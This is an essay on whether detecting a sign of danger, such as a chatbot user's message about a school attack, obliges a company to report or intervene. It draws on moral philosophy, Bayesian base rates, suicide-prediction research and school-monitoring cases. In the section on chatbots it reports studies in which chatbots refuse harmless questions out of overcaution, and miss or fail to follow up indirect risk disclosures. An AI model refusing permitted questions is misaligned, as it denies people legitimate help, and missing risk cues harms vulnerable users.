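# Does Detecting a Risk Create a Duty to Intervene or Report?

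## What it means to say that detection creates a duty

Therapists, teachers, banks and online services often see signs of serious harm before it happens. Ethics and law both ask what they must then do. On one view, whoever sees the danger must step in or report it. On another, detection alone is not enough to create that duty, because a sign of danger can mislead and whoever sees it may have no right to act on it. Therapists have long faced this question. AI companies now face it in practice, and some pass users' conversations to the police. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) call it proactive referral when a company reports a user's private conversation to the authorities without being asked. They describe a dilemma in which a referral can lead to the investigation of someone who merely confided a dangerous thought,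 while silence can precede a killing, as OpenAI's did before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Suppose a user of a chat service types a message about attacking a school. A classifier, which is software that scores text for signs of danger, gives the message a high score and puts it in a queue. This flag is a risk signal, meaning an observation or automated flag that raises the estimated probability of serious harm. Detection occurs when the company's system registers that signal. At that moment, nobody at the company has read the message. The writer may be a student with a weapon and a date in mind, a teenager showing off, a novelist, or a pupil repeating what a frightening classmate said.

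### Three claims in one sentence

"Detection creates a duty" can mean at least three things about this case, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

The fixed-action claim is that the flag obliges the company to take one specific action, such as calling the police. This is a determinate duty. American law imposes one for a different harm. Cheon and colleagues note that online providers with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearing house, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues against a similar law for violent threats. It predicts that companies, out of caution, would send the police large numbers of referrals based on ambiguous messages. Because this prediction is about how firms respond to legal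 liability, it counts for less against a purely moral duty to call the police, which carries no fine.

The protection claim requires less. The company must act to make an attack less likely, but it may choose how: suspend the account, put the user in touch with a crisis line, warn the school, or call the police. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, took roughly this position in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). He said that once his team becomes aware of such content, it has an obligation to act, perhaps ethical rather than legal, even if the user turns out not to have been serious. California's Tarasoff ruling of 1976 placed the same kind of duty on therapists, which, as Lawfare explains, was a duty to protect in general and not only to warn.

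The procedural claim is that the company must assess the signal, make a reasoned decision about how to respond, and answer for that decision. The claim does not specify the response in advance. From here on, "procedural responsibility" refers to this duty. A report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, proposes a legal version. Chat providers would have to maintain, disclose and follow a policy for escalating signs of violence, but would have no general duty to monitor users. The proposal is not purely procedural, because it provides for referral of credible, specific and imminent threats after human review, which comes close to fixing the response in the most serious cases.

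Two imaginary companies show how much the claims differ. At the first, a trained reviewer reads the school message and the conversation around it, finds a chapter of a thriller, writes down the reasons and closes the file. That company has fully met the procedural claim. But if the duty attaches at detection, it has breached the other two, because it neither called the police nor did anything protective. At the second company, software forwards every flag to the police without anyone reading the messages. This company satisfies the fixed-action claim, and perhaps the protection claim, but fails the procedural one.

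A defender of the protection claim would probably say that the first company did nothing wrong, because there was no danger to protect anyone from. That seems right, but it makes the duty depend on what the review found, so detection no longer triggers it. Zadig's own account mixes detection with what a review finds. He said that judging whether a threat is urgent enough to report takes research into where the user lives, what they have posted before, and whether they appear to have the means to carry it out.

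### Duties that other duties can outweigh

Much also depends on how strong the alleged duty is. The standard tool for this question comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he imagined someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Ross thought the person should break it, but would still feel compunction and owe the friend some amends. He concluded that the promise created a "prima facie duty" to turn up, which the duty to relieve distress outweighed.

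Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist, and he meant a real one. Later philosophers often write "pro tanto" instead. A pro tanto duty counts in favour of an action, but other duties can outweigh it. An all-things-considered duty, which Ross called "duty proper", is what an agent must do given all the relevant reasons. He compared the relation to gravity, which tends to move one body towards another, although the body's actual path depends on all the forces acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes the same idea as balancing considerations for and against an act before reaching a verdict.

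Several of Ross's duties apply to the flagged message. Beneficence, the duty to do good to others, favours calling the police for the sake of the pupils. Non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others, favours not calling, because the user may be harmless and the call could bring armed officers to their door. If the company promised its users privacy, fidelity to that promise is another reason not to call. Ross thought non-maleficence more binding than beneficence, so a small net gain does not justify harming someone, though a very large one can. Preventing a massacre would be a very large gain, but the company cannot tell from the flag alone whether there is a massacre to prevent.

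The claim that detection creates a duty is modest and hard to deny if it refers to a pro tanto duty, since a possible attack on a school is a reason to do something. The dispute is about whether there is an all-things-considered duty, which nobody can establish without also considering the reasons against acting.

Ross offered no formula for that step. He wrote that a person must study the situation as fully as possible until they form a considered opinion ("it is never more") about which duty is most pressing. Even then, they take what he called a moral risk. This earlier view resembles the procedural claim, but Ross was describing someone who already has duties, and he did not separately argue that a warning sign alone creates them.

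Ross also distinguished doing the right act from being blameless. On his 1930 view, a reviewer who reasonably takes the school message for fiction when it is actually a plan has failed to do the right act but deserves no blame. The procedural claim is mostly about blame, since a company can carry out its review properly and still get the answer wrong.

### Duties that leave room for choice

A duty's weight does not determine how precisely it specifies what a person must do. The usual starting point for describing a duty's content is Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, in Kant's words, "allows no exception in the interest of inclination". A debtor, for example, may not keep the money he owes because he would enjoy spending it. An imperfect duty, such as beneficence, requires a person to adopt an end, in this case the happiness of others, but leaves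 what Kant described as a latitude for doing more or less. It governs maxims, the policies on which people act, and does not prescribe particular actions.

Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, finds two kinds of latitude in Kant's texts. One concerns which act to perform, such as volunteering at a hospital or at a food bank. The other concerns how much to do, and only imperfect duties have it. If I owe a colleague five dollars, I can pay in cash, by cheque or through an app, but I cannot settle the debt with one dollar. So even a perfect duty can leave open which act fulfils it. Under the fixed-action claim, the company has a determinate duty to call the police and cannot fulfil it by warning the school instead, which makes the duty narrower than anything Kant needed.

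Kant's readers disagree about how much latitude an imperfect duty leaves. Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld defend a "rigorist" reading, on which a person may pass up a chance to help only when another duty stands in the way (Timmermann also allows for sheer impossibility). Galvin defends a "latitudinal" reading, on which people may sometimes decline to help in order to pursue their own ends. If the company's duty to protect the pupils is imperfect, a rigorist might accept the user's claim to privacy as an excuse for inaction, but not the cost of hiring reviewers, unless another duty required the company to avoid that cost. On Galvin's reading, cost could sometimes be an excuse, although he adds that a token effort would not meet the duty. These readings have limited application here because both interpret what Kant wrote about helping people in general, and an emergency may leave much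 less latitude. But neither would support a company policy of never helping anyone whom a flagged message might endanger, because Kant's argument rules out that kind of maxim.

### May and must

If a company has a duty to report, it is not free to stay silent, as it would be if it were only permitted to report. Duties and permissions are easy to confuse in this field because many of the relevant laws prohibit disclosure but make an exception for emergencies, and an exception that mentions danger to life can look like an order to act.

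The Stored Communications Act, the American statute on when providers may disclose stored messages, is an example. According to the text on FindLaw, a provider may give communications to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". The word "requires" describes the emergency that the provider must believe in, and the provision as a whole permits disclosure. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act applies directly to chatbot companies, and they read American law as permitting emergency disclosure without requiring it.

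Texas has been the most explicit that permission to disclose a threat does not create a duty to disclose it. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), in the text published by FindLaw, the Texas Supreme Court declined to give therapists a duty to warn people whom their patients threaten, citing the state's confidentiality statute. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2019 endorsed that decision on the ground that "may" grants discretion and does not impose a requirement. The Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code* now provides that no exception to a patient's confidentiality creates "an independent duty or requirement to disclose". The terminology is less clear elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI counts 17 American states with a "permissive" duty to warn or protect, which lets therapists disclose threats and is therefore a permission, not a duty, in the terms used here.

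Cheon and colleagues set out eight criteria for proactive referral and label several of them "required", including serious harm to life or physical safety and a human review before the referral. The label means that a referral cannot be justified without them. A company whose referral would meet every criterion has shown that it may make the referral, but Cheon and colleagues do not set out to answer whether it must.

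Legal permission removes one obstacle to reporting the school message, but it doesn't settle the moral question. The company may still have a moral obligation to report it, and Zadig's remark about an ethical obligation that may not be a legal one describes this possibility.

### The argument, step by step

These distinctions allow a short argument against the fixed-action claim and for the procedural one. The argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from different debates, and writers who hold one of these claims need not accept the rest.

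1. A risk signal is not yet knowledge. The flag makes an attack more probable, but the company does not thereby know that the user is planning one.
2. Knowledge does not confer authority to act, meaning the ability, permission and standing to take a given response. (Standing is the moral position that makes a matter one's business to interfere in.) Even a company that knew of the plan might not know which school to warn.
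3. Neither knowledge nor authority suffices for an obligation to take a particular action.
4. So detection alone fixes no action.
5. Yet ignoring a signal is not innocent. A company that leaves the flag unread has made a choice that puts other people at risk.
6. So detection creates a procedural responsibility: to assess the signal, decide for reasons and answer for the decision.

The closest published account comes from Cheon and colleagues, who divide proactive referral into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. They hold that each new stage needs its own justification, so a good reason to scan messages does not by itself justify sending one to the police. They are concerned with privacy, however, and do not argue for the fifth premise.

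The intermediate conclusion, that detection alone does not determine what action to take, needs slightly more support than the three premises above it provide. People are right to leave a building when a fire alarm sounds, even though they don't know that there is a fire. A signal can be enough to create a duty when the response is easy and harms no one. The argument therefore assumes that calling the police about a named person is a different kind of response, which requires more than an alarm. The argument also allows legislators to require a specific response to a given finding, as they have done for child abuse material. The duty then comes from the statute and the finding together.

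The third premise is the most disputed. It must hold even when knowledge is combined with authority to support the conclusion, and opponents challenge it on this point. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* treats special knowledge of a serious danger as the starting point for a duty, using the Tarasoff ruling as its model.

The fifth premise conflicts with the traditional common-law rule, under which bystanders generally have no duty to warn strangers. In *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn*, Bachar (2024) asks whether people with credible knowledge of coming harm should have such a duty, and calls the question urgent. The premise goes further than her question because, under it, someone who has only a signal and chose not to look into it is at fault.

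By comparison, the first premise is uncontroversial as a matter of definition. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, cautions that its detections "are not evidence of harm to any individual user" and should not be the basis for judgments about particular people. Its detectors score the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages, so the warning applies to the school case only by analogy. The disagreement is over how far a signal falls short of knowledge, which depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how rare real attackers are among the people who write such things.

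## What a risk signal shows

How much a flag on the school message shows depends partly on what share of the service's users are planning an attack. Suppose that 10 of its 1,000,000 users are planning one. This share, called the base rate, is then 1 in 100,000. The numbers here and for the classifier below are invented, but the method works with any others.

### From a flag to a probability

The classifier's sensitivity, the share of people planning an attack that it flags, is 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10 planners. Its specificity, the share of harmless users it does not flag, is 99.9%, so it flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless users, or about 1,000 people. Of the roughly 1,009 flagged users, 9 are planning an attack. That share, about 0.9%, is the classifier's positive predictive value.

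More than 99% of the users the classifier flags are harmless. It is right about 99.9% of harmless users, but there are so many of them that the remaining 0.1% far outnumber the dangerous users it flags. A manager who hears the 99.9% figure may wrongly conclude that a flagged user is almost certainly dangerous.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

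positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The calculation is shorter with odds. The likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a planner than a harmless user. Here it is 900. The odds that a user is a planner were 1 to 99,999 before the flag, and multiplying them by 900 gives about 9 to 1,000. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds remain low because planners are very rare.

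Suppose a human reviewer then reads the flagged messages, recognises 80% of the real planners and clears 98% of the harmless users. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the classifier's, on average 7.2 planners and about 20 harmless users remain flagged, so about 26% of those users are real planners.

| Group | Real planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
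| All users | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, then confirmed by the reviewer | 7.2 | about 20 | 26% |
| Flagged, then cleared by the reviewer | 1.8 | about 980 | 0.18% |

The chance that a flagged user is planning an attack is less than 1 in 100 before review and about 1 in 4 for those still flagged afterward, but the review misses 1.8 more planners. People the reviewer clears are still about 180 times as likely to be planning an attack as users in general.

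The 26% figure depends heavily on the reviewer making different mistakes from the classifier. Both may well mistake a realistic thriller for a real case. If the reviewer cleared only 80% of the harmless users the classifier flagged, about 200 of them would remain, and the share of real cases would fall to 3.5%.

The base rate matters just as much. About 8% of the classifier's flags would be right if 100 of the million users were planners, but fewer than 0.1% would be if only one were. A company would struggle to find out the base rate among its users, since it rarely learns what the people it flagged went on to do.

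### When a probability is high enough to act

A probability does not say what to do. For that, the company also needs to know what it gains by acting when the user is a real planner (B, for benefit) and what it costs to act when the user is harmless (C). If p is the probability that the user is a planner, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Its expected gain is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

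p > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Pauker and Kassirer developed the model for medicine. *The threshold model revisited* explains that the threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. In the school case, B is only the harm that acting would prevent, which is smaller than the full harm of an attack. A referral that police never follow up has almost no benefit, however dangerous the user is.

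Suppose B is 1,000, on a scale where needlessly asking a user whether they are all right does 1 unit of harm. A mistaken police referral might do 50 units of harm if it ends in an awkward conversation on the doorstep, or 5,000 if it is likely to end in an arrest or an injury.

| Response | C | Action threshold | Bare flag (0.9%) | Flag confirmed by review (26%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check-in question | 1 | 0.1% | act | act |
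| Police referral, mild consequences | 50 | 4.8% | do not act | act |
| Police referral, grave consequences | 5,000 | 83% | do not act | do not act |

The message and the classifier's score are the same in every row. The rows differ in how bad a mistake would be, which the score doesn't measure. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes the general point that Bayesian decision theory requires a loss function as well as a probability. People may also disagree about how bad a given mistake is. According to *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for the same decision.

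A defender of the fixed-action claim could answer that B and C have correct values, even if people disagree about them, and that the signal and those values together fix an action. This may be true, but the duty would then come from both the signal and the values. That is consistent with the reconstructed argument, which is only that detection is not enough by itself.

The table also gives the check-in question the same benefit as a call to the police, though a question probably stops fewer attacks. If the question's benefit were 100, its threshold would be just under 1%, slightly above the probability that the flag alone supports.

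Often the best response to an intermediate probability is to find out more. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the single threshold in two for cases where a further, imperfect test is available. The doctor rules the disease out if its probability is below the lower threshold, treats it if the probability is above the upper one, and orders the test if the probability is in between. Reading the conversation around a flagged message is a test of this kind.

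### The objection from high stakes

Someone who wants the company to call the police at the first flag can accept this arithmetic but dispute the values used in it. They might argue that B should be far higher than 1,000 because a massacre is so much worse than an unwelcome visit from the police. Doctors reason this way about some diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly.

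The objection is right that high stakes can justify action at low probability. If B is 10,000 and a mistaken referral means a loss of 50, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the flag alone passes it. But passing the threshold shows only that a referral is better than doing nothing. The company could also read the messages first. Referring all 1,009 flagged users would bring an expected gain of 40,000 (9 × 10,000, minus 1,000 × 50). Referring only those the reviewer confirms would bring 71,000, before subtracting the loss from the review. So reading first is better unless the loss from each review is more than about 30, or the delay lets an attack happen.

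This reply fails at still higher stakes. Once B passes about 27,000, the company does better to refer every flagged user, including those the reviewer has cleared. Defending that policy means accepting that reaching one real planner is worth about 540 mistaken referrals. Some people would accept this if each mistake meant a polite visit. It is harder to accept if some visits go badly, which is a real risk because police who expect a school shooter are unlikely to treat the call as routine. Similarly, *Piloting a new method* notes that clinicians want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, even though lung cancer is lethal, because the treatment does so much damage.

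Letting B rise without limit creates a further difficulty. With C at 50, a B above about 50 million would justify referring all one million users because one of them is a planner, even though the classifier had not flagged roughly 999,000 of them. Few people would accept that, which suggests that expected gains are not all that matters. One remedy is W. D. Ross's view that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, which in these terms means giving C extra weight.

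### How accurate real predictions are

The invented classifier is much better than most tools researchers have tested on real people. The largest body of evidence concerns suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. In these studies, researchers trained algorithms, mostly on health records, to predict who would die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm.

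For suicide, the pooled sensitivity was 45%, meaning the algorithms missed more than half of the people who died, and the specificity was 95%. Likelihood ratios across outcomes ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, compared with 900 for the invented classifier. At the base rates in the studies, about 6% of the people flagged for suicide died by suicide, and 16% to 17% of those flagged for self-harm later harmed themselves.

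Spittal and colleagues calculated how often flags with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be right in different groups. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, 0.1% of flags for suicide would be right. Among people who had just left hospital after self-harm, 17% of flags for suicide and 66% of flags for further self-harm would be right.

A study's design can hide how much the base rate matters. In a case-control study, researchers choose how many people with and without the outcome to include, and often take equal numbers. One such study in the review covered 600 children in emergency departments. Nearly half had harmed themselves, and 90% of those its algorithm flagged had done so. In a population where 2% of children harm themselves, fewer than one in five of the children the same algorithm flagged would have done so. Spittal and colleagues also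 judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

If a classifier for school attackers had the pooled sensitivity and specificity of suicide prediction models, it would flag about 50,000 of the million users, and about 1 flag in 11,000 would be correct. This comparison probably underestimates the classifier's accuracy, because a message about attacking a school may state an intention, which could be much more predictive than the patient history in a health record.

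Shortening the period makes prediction harder still, because fewer events happen in a week than in six months. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* describes a recent model that flagged the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. About 1.6% of those flagged died by suicide within 180 days, but only about 0.2% did so within seven days. The seven-day figure is closer to what a company needs to know when deciding whether to call the police, because emergencies develop over days.

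In a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny, fewer than 4 in 100 high-risk predictions proved correct, while most of the people who died by suicide came from the group he had rated low-risk. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) discusses this study and concludes that mental health services should give every patient an adequate standard of care and stop basing interventions on predicted risk. Spittal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for people treated in hospital for self-harm. A hospital can do this because every patient there is already receiving care. A chat company cannot offer a million users an assessment, so it needs some way of choosing among them.

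Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics have made too much of low predictive values, which mean little until one knows what happens to the people flagged. A low value may be acceptable if the response does no harm and has other benefits. Fazel helped to develop one of the tools they defend, but their argument follows from the action threshold and doesn't depend on that tool.

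*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Eric Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) uses an economic model to estimate what share of the people flagged for a suicide attempt must be real cases for an intervention to be cost-effective. The minimum was 0.8% for safety planning and follow-up phone calls, and 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapy's minimum is higher because it costs more. HealthDay gives the annual health care cost as $96 for the follow-up and $1,088 for the therapy.

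Many of the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reject look accurate enough, by these thresholds, to be used to decide who gets a phone call. That conclusion and theirs can both be right, because a call and an involuntary admission to hospital have very different consequences. But the model's thresholds are for help that people can refuse, and would not carry over to detention or a police visit.

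*Suicide risk and REDCap* describes a low-burden response to risk signals. In a suicide prevention trial, participants' survey answers triggered 200 automated alerts. A clinician decided that 125 needed a call and reached the participant in 89 cases. The clinician judged one participant to be at high acute risk, five at intermediate risk and the rest at low risk. For those at low risk, the response was only a phone call from a clinician, and they had already joined a suicide prevention study.

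Algorithms can also do better than the people they would assist. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 in the emergency department of one American children's hospital. Staff asked patients a standard set of questions about suicide. Separately, the researchers trained an algorithm on some patients' records and tested it on others. They set it to flag about 8% of patients, the same share that the questions flagged.

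Over the following months and years, 495 of the patients received treatment for a suicide attempt. The algorithm had flagged 51% of them and the questions 37%. Of all the patients the algorithm flagged, 16% later attempted suicide, compared with 11% of those the questions flagged. Among the 495, the algorithm alone flagged 125, the questions alone flagged 55, both flagged 126, and neither flagged the remaining 189.

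The comparison may slightly understate the accuracy of the questions. Patients who screened positive went on to further assessment and treatment, which may have prevented some attempts and so made correct warnings look false. The algorithm's flags led to no such care, because the researchers ran it afterwards. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a clinician's judgement is always the better test. Even the algorithm's accuracy was modest, since 84% of the young people it flagged had no recorded attempt during the study.

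Violence is closer to the school case than suicide is. Seyedsalehi and Fazel mention OxMIV, a tool for predicting violence, which researchers have evaluated among people in England with a first episode of psychosis. But those patients have clinical histories, while a chat company may have little more than the messages.

### What chatbots detect

Chatbots raise a different problem, because the system that might notice the danger is also the one holding the conversation. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, an American crisis service, reviews studies of how chatbots respond when users disclose suicidal thoughts. Chatbots have become much better at recognising explicit statements, but they do worse when the disclosure is indirect or spread over several messages, as it often is with teenagers. In one study, they responded inappropriately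 at least 20% of the time to prompts such as a mention of losing a job followed by a question about tall bridges. Other research found that chatbots were too cautious and refused harmless questions, such as what suicide is.

Almost all of these studies used prompts that researchers had written, usually one message at a time. Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on detection in real conversations with consumer chatbots, and concluded that its accuracy there is unknown. So the 0.9% in the school example has no measured equivalent for chatbots, even for suicide.

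Chatbots seem to have the most difficulty with intermediate levels of risk. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies. In one, researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions that experts had graded by risk, repeating each question 100 times. All three chatbots declined to answer the most dangerous questions, and two of them always answered the safest, but the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. That study tested models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result may not apply to current chatbots.

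Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, in 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, giving 270 ratings on each aspect of safety. Clinicians found that the chatbot had missed a sign of risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53% they found that it had failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. On this evidence, the chatbots usually noticed the danger but often didn't ask about it, which is the least demanding response in the table above.

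The same study offers a rough check on the assumption that a human reviewer recognises 80% of real cases. The researchers had instructed each simulated user to display a set level of suicide risk. The clinicians' ratings matched that level 72% of the time, and when they didn't, they were nearly always too low. Some of the mismatches probably occurred because simulated users played their part badly. But the clinicians had 8 to 21 years of experience, and a company's reviewers may have much less.

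### What a false alarm costs

There is less research on C than on accuracy. McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018) wrote in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* that the frequency and severity of harms to people wrongly identified as suicidal were not well known. Some of the best recent evidence comes from American schools, where software scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices.

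In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of one such program, Gaggle, which sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. In one photography class, the software wrongly detected nudity and deleted students' pictures from their accounts. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

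The officials who said a third of Gaggle's alerts were worth attention were counting anything that deserved a second look. That is a much lower bar than a planned attack, so the figure does not show that Gaggle is far more accurate than the invented classifier. The officials also said that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. According to EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the software, Gaggle claims, based on measures it designed itself, to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. An outsider cannot easily test this claim, because when no death follows an alert, the alert may have saved the pupil's life or the pupil may never have been in danger.

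The harm to a pupil depends mostly on what adults do after the alert. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan wrote an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on a school chat. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother and the family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

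Lurye also describes a case in which Snapchat's software detected a girl's joke about school shootings in a private story. The company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

Alerts about suicide can also lead to compulsion. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. These figures don't measure how many of those children were in real danger. For a child who was, a short stay in hospital may have done more good than harm. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging, not helpful. If so, the examination can do harm even when the alert is correct, which lowers B as well as raising C.

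Monitoring also affects pupils who are never arrested or sent to hospital. Students in Lawrence have sued the district. In their complaint, quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World, they allege "drag-net searches and seizures" of every student's expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing. One former student told Lurye that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

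A company that passes on an alert usually cannot choose whether it leads to a teachable moment or a night in a cell, because the school or the police decide that. The company has to estimate C before it knows how they will respond.

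## When a signal amounts to knowledge

Few people would say that the company knows a flagged user is planning an attack when the probability is 0.9%, or even 26%. Even if a better classifier were right about 99 of every 100 users it flagged, it is not obvious that a flag would give the company knowledge, because a high probability can fall short of knowledge.

### The gatecrashers

A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue John, but all they know about him is that he was there. The probability that he got in without paying is 99%, but it seems wrong for a court to rule against him on that figure alone. A video of John climbing the fence would seem to be enough for a ruling against him, even if such videos are misleading one time in a hundred.

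*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses this case alongside one about a bus that caused an accident. A court will accept the testimony of an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time and says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. It typically won't accept the fact that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, even though the chance of a mistake is the same. This is called the proof paradox, in which two pieces of evidence make a claim equally probable but only one of them seems able to prove it.

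The puzzle also arises outside court. Before seeing the result, someone whose lottery ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it lost. They do know once they read in a newspaper that other numbers won, even if the risk of a misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that their ticket won.

A classifier that was right 99% of the time could resemble either kind of evidence. A flag based only on a user's age, location and hours of use would be like John's presence in the stadium, while a flag that responded to what the user wrote would be closer to the video.

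### Evidence that the plan itself produced

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) explains the difference by causation. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She cannot see its colour, but six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That makes it 60% probable that Red Cab was responsible, but the company's share of the taxis has no causal connection with the accident. A witness who said the taxi looked red would provide what lawyers call individualised evidence, because the taxi would have looked red because it was red. News of a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also count, because the party could explain the accident.

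Thomson thinks this matters because a jury that relies on the numbers alone can reach the right verdict only by luck. Individualised evidence offers a kind of guarantee, although a jury can be mistaken about whether it has one.

The school message is individualised evidence of a plan if the plan caused the user to write it. But a flag from a classifier that responds to violent language is individualised evidence only that someone wrote violent language, which novelists also do. Similarly, Mrs Smith's testimony is individualised evidence that a taxi came at her, but not that the taxi was red, because its colour had nothing to do with why it looked like a taxi. The company needs evidence of something that distinguishes planners from novelists. A reviewer might find it earlier in the conversation, where the user asks when a particular school unlocks its doors and complains that an ammunition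 order is late.

The classifier's statistical method doesn't count against the flag. Thomson accepts that hiring figures can be individualised evidence of racial discrimination, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant.

### Whether the company would have believed it anyway

Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. A court's belief that John didn't buy a ticket is not sensitive if it rests on attendance figures, because the figures would have been the same had he bought one, and the court would still have found against him. A belief based on video of him on the fence is sensitive, since there would probably have been no such video if he had bought a ticket.

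Among statistical measures, this is closest to specificity, since both concern what happens when the person is harmless. It is different from the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of planners it flags.

A flag based on a user's age and location fails the test, because these would be the same if the user weren't planning an attack. A flag based on the message does better, since most people who aren't planning an attack never write anything like it. It still fails if the user would otherwise have written the same words as fiction. Reading the conversation helps if the reviewer would have noticed, in that case, signs that it was fiction.

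The evidence against John makes his guilt almost certain, but it would have been the same if he were innocent. The classifier from the earlier example has the opposite weakness. It passes the sensitivity test because it rarely flags harmless users, yet most of the users it flags are harmless. Passing the test is therefore not enough for knowledge. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity makes a belief better, other things being equal.

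They also deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty, while the other lacks that virtue but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They distrust statistics for the practical reason that relying on them in court weakens the incentive to obey the law. If John expects the court to convict him because nearly everyone else sneaked in, he gains little by buying a ticket.

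Reporting users because of their age and location would have the same defect, because dropping a plan would not protect them from a report. Reporting them for what they write gives them a reason to change what they do, though someone with a plan may only stop writing about it.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to both the causal and the sensitivity accounts. Michael Pardo argues that courts should instead require safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply that their account can handle the counterexamples, and they question whether safety has the value Pardo gives it. The school case doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, since causation and sensitivity both favour a flag based on the message over one based on a profile,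 and both give the company a reason to read further.

### Belief and degrees of belief

In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak distinguishes believing something from having a degree of confidence in it, which philosophers call a credence. In her version of the bus case, one company owns 80% of the buses of the relevant colour. In a second case, an eyewitness who is right 75% of the time identifies the bus. We can reasonably be more confident about whose bus it was in the first case, but only the second seems to justify a belief about it. If that is right, no level of confidence automatically amounts to belief.

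Belief and credence also differ in when they count as mistaken. If the message turns out to come from a thriller, a reviewer who believed the user was planning an attack was mistaken, but one who thought there was a 26% chance need not have been. Buchak argues that our practice of holding people responsible depends on belief and that credence cannot replace it. On her view, a 26% credence could justify asking the user a question, but not blaming them for planning an attack.

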